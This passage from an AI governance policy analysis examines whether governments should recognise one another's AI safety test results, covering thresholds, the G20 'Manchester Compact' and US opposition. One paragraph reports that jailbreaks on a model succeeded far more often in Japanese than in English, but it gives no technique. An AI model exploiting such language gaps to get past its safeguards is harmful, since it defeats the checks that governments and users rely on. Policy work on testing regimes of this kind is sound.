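Two governments can accept the same measurement and still make different decisions. Suppose a test finds that a model gives a novice usable help in 20% of attempts at a dangerous task. A government that intervenes at 10% would want the developer to strengthen the model's safeguards, while one that intervenes at 30% would allow the release. Thurnherr and colleagues expect such differences and suggest that the British and European bodies align how they set and measure thresholds, but each choose its own level.

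Legal duties also differ. The EU imposes obligations according to risk, while the UK prefers a lighter approach (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The UK institute was never meant to declare a system safe, so it issues no certificate that the EU could recognise. Even a perfect UK test could not replace the evaluation that the AI Office must arrange before it orders a developer to reduce a systemic risk.

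The model may also behave differently in the country that relies on the test. In the Network's second exercise, jailbreaks worked on one model far more often in Japanese than in English, so the Japanese government would have learned little from an English test of the model's safeguards. Any recognition agreement would have to state which languages, safeguards and versions of the product the result covers.

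### Proposals for recognising results

In their March 2025 brief, Thurnherr and colleagues reserve mutual recognition for material that is not sensitive and work that need not be repeated, particularly if a robust body of evidence already exists. These conditions would suit well-understood tests of released models but exclude most national security tests before a release, when a developer would benefit most from facing one tester instead of several.

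Their other ideas could help the two bodies prepare to recognise each other's results. The bodies could develop consistent ways to accredit the people who build evaluations, so that each knew the other's tests had met a certain standard. They could also meet regularly to interpret results. Both seem more practical starting points than a general promise of recognition, because officials would learn where their judgements differ before they had to rely on each other's results.

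The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, proposes a similar order. Zeng Yi of Renmin University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the work, and contributors included Chinese developers, the British Standards Institution and European safety groups. They recommend that countries first exchange methods and evaluate models jointly, and then "gradually explore" recognising results. They say testers who use different risk categories, benchmarks and attack tasks can reach different conclusions about the same model, so testers first need ways to compare their conditions.

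They also propose records that would make recognition easier to check. Each would name the assessor and list the scope of the assessment, the risks found, the measures the developer took and the date of the next review. Major new versions would get a new review, and the assessor would retest the model after a fix. The review date matters because developers update models so often that a result without an expiry date would soon describe a version nobody uses.

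Chinese and Western experts both put their names to this sequence, which is of some interest because China is outside the Network. The contributors state that their report does not represent any country's position, however, so it commits no government. Their survey of 24 countries also suggests that few could take part as equals. Fewer than 40% (at most nine) had relatively stable arrangements for adversarial testing and safety audits, and fewer than 30% (at most seven) had them for notifying other countries of risks and holding joint exercises. The survey relied on public information and may have missed confidential work. Still, "mutual" recognition would in practice mean that many governments accept others' results and have none to offer in return.

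A central body could replace the many separate agreements. If every pair of the Network's ten members negotiated its own terms, they would need 45 agreements. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would grow out of the Network. The agency would harmonise national rules, monitor compliance and eventually trial data centre inspections. Under the proposal, countries without a certified system of regulation could not import the most advanced chips.

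Belfield's design deals with differing thresholds by having governments agree on safeguards together and an agency monitor them. But it would require far more than the Network's members have ever accepted. They have agreed on how to record a model's settings, but not on what score should stop a release. Belfield expected building such institutions to take years or decades.

### What could go wrong

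Two institutes that use the same testing methods may miss the same problems, which reduces the benefit of a second test. Recognising another institute's result without retesting removes that benefit entirely. As a hypothetical example, suppose each of two institutes has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous capability. If their errors are independent, both will miss it 4% of the time. If half of each institute's misses come from a fault in a shared method, both will miss it about 11% of the time. If the second institute recognises the first one's result without retesting, the chance of missing it stays at 20%.

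The Network's pilot supports the worry. Singapore's faulty score was discovered because two other institutes had run the same test, which they might not have done under full recognition of each other's results.

Recognition could also weaken the checks on developers. If a positive result from any participating country counted everywhere, a company would have an incentive to choose the institute with the least time, the least access or a reputation for leniency. Governments could prevent this by agreeing which body tests which model, or by accepting only results from tests with a minimum level of access. The second option would require them to negotiate that access with developers, and several governments have struggled to get any.

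The sovereignty objection is partly about control and partly about values. A government that relies on a foreign tester is less able to re-examine models when its own priorities change. The partner may also neglect subjects that matter to the government, such as bias, which the UK institute does not focus on. Finally, the government cannot be sure that the partner will continue testing.

Closer recognition often brings pressure to follow the other side's rules. According to techUK, under the November summit statement the UK would ensure outcomes consistent with the relevant EU measures whenever it and the EU agree to cooperate on a supply chain. The supply chains covered include emerging technologies. Nobody has proposed this for AI tests, but the EU might reasonably ask for something similar before its regulator relied on British results.

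These objections are strongest against automatic recognition of conclusions. Governments could avoid much of the harm by accepting one another's measurements on released models, repeating a random sample of the tasks, and keeping the right to rerun the whole test. Two separate tests are probably worthwhile for biological weapons or loss of control, where a missed danger could be catastrophic. Recognition would free scarce staff from routine work to do these second tests.

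### British plans for the G20

The British government hopes to establish shared standards through the G20, which it will chair in 2027. Burnham told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that he would seek "a single set of global principles and standards" to secure the transparency and access that governments need to prepare, according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*. ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) reported that his model was the small working groups the G20 formed during the 2008 financial crisis. Those groups agreed on principles, which each country then put into practice itself.

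In the same speech he announced an AI partnership with the United States to protect critical infrastructure and described the UK institute as working side by side with the Americans. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked developers to withhold new models from the UK institute, so the two governments evidently had not agreed on who could test a model first.

On 30 November Burnham named the plan the "Manchester Compact" and set out four aims. People should keep control of AI systems, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and the technology should benefit the public. 10 Downing Street said the institute would publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami this December. Leaders are meant to agree the compact at a summit in Manchester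 on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

The third aim bears most directly on shared testing, but it is still very general. It does not specify who would choose the experts, how much of a model they would see, or whether one country would accept the findings of experts approved by another. The institute's standards could settle how much the experts see, since its staff know what access a useful test requires. The other two questions are for governments to decide. The plan has support from outside the AI field. Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026) reported that Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey called in November for more international cooperation on testing new models.

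Choosing the G20 changes which countries take part. It brings in China and India, which are not members of the Network. It leaves out Singapore, a Network member whose institute helped lead all three joint exercises, and Kenya, which is not a G20 member in its own right. Unless Britain invites them, the countries drafting the compact will lack some of the people who know best how international tests go wrong.

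Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that ministers will seek agreement on common safeguards before they introduce AI legislation at home, despite pressure from Parliament. This sequence avoids a British law that a later agreement might contradict. But if ministers wait for the Manchester summit, the institute will probably have no legal powers for at least another year, and its position in negotiations with developers will not change.

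Few people seem to know what form the compact will take. A Politico analysis relayed by enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* on 4 December quotes a senior figure who wants something close to a "coalition of the willing". According to the analysis, Burnham will probably avoid any major move in Miami and begin private talks instead. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) also reports that the government is aiming for a coalition. On the same day, the King presented a set of principles to executives from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. One is that developers and deployers should share responsibility for foreseeable harms. The principles add goodwill but no testing procedure, because they are not meant to shape future regulation.

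Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the UK needs both the United States and China to participate. For testing, American participation matters more at present, because the models that foreign institutes most want to examine are largely American. A coalition without the United States could agree on report formats and recognise its members' tests of released models, but it could not offer them early access to American models.

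### American standards and American objections

The US government has openly opposed global regulation of AI. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. He argued that a good future with AI depends on national independence and sovereignty. In December, a Politico analysis still described the administration as resisting international regulation.

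This leaves some room for cooperation. Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* reported that American diplomats supported work with "like-minded nations" and standards that the United States could help shape. President Trump also proposed an AI-enabled system to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. An agency like Belfield's is therefore very unlikely to win American support soon, but a common report format might, especially if NIST helped write it. China's membership in the G20 makes support for even a common format harder to win, because American officials want their standards to counter authoritarian influence.

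The administration is also developing standards at home. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These steps carry out the voluntary accord the companies signed with President Trump in September.

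The audits could help foreign governments if the companies let them read the reports. An auditor who has already checked how a company secures its models and responds to warnings could spare several institutes from asking the same questions. The institutes would still need to evaluate the models, because good internal controls do not show what a model can do. The timing is also a problem, since the UK institute plans to publish its standards before the Miami meeting and the American ones will follow within weeks. If the two teams do not compare drafts, developers may face two sets of requirements that no one has tried to reconcile, and they will almost certainly give priority to the American set.

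Congress could change the American side of any exchange. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, published on 4 December, compares three major proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator for advanced AI in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None is law. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a release, giving British testers a fixed point to plan around. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they might see far more than a visiting institute does.

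A regulator of this kind would also remove one legal obstacle in Europe, because it would clearly count as a "regulatory authority", and the EU may send confidential findings to such authorities on certain conditions. The secrecy rules that Congress wrote for it would determine what it could send back to Brussels or London. Developers might also become more guarded with it, as they already are with the AI Office.
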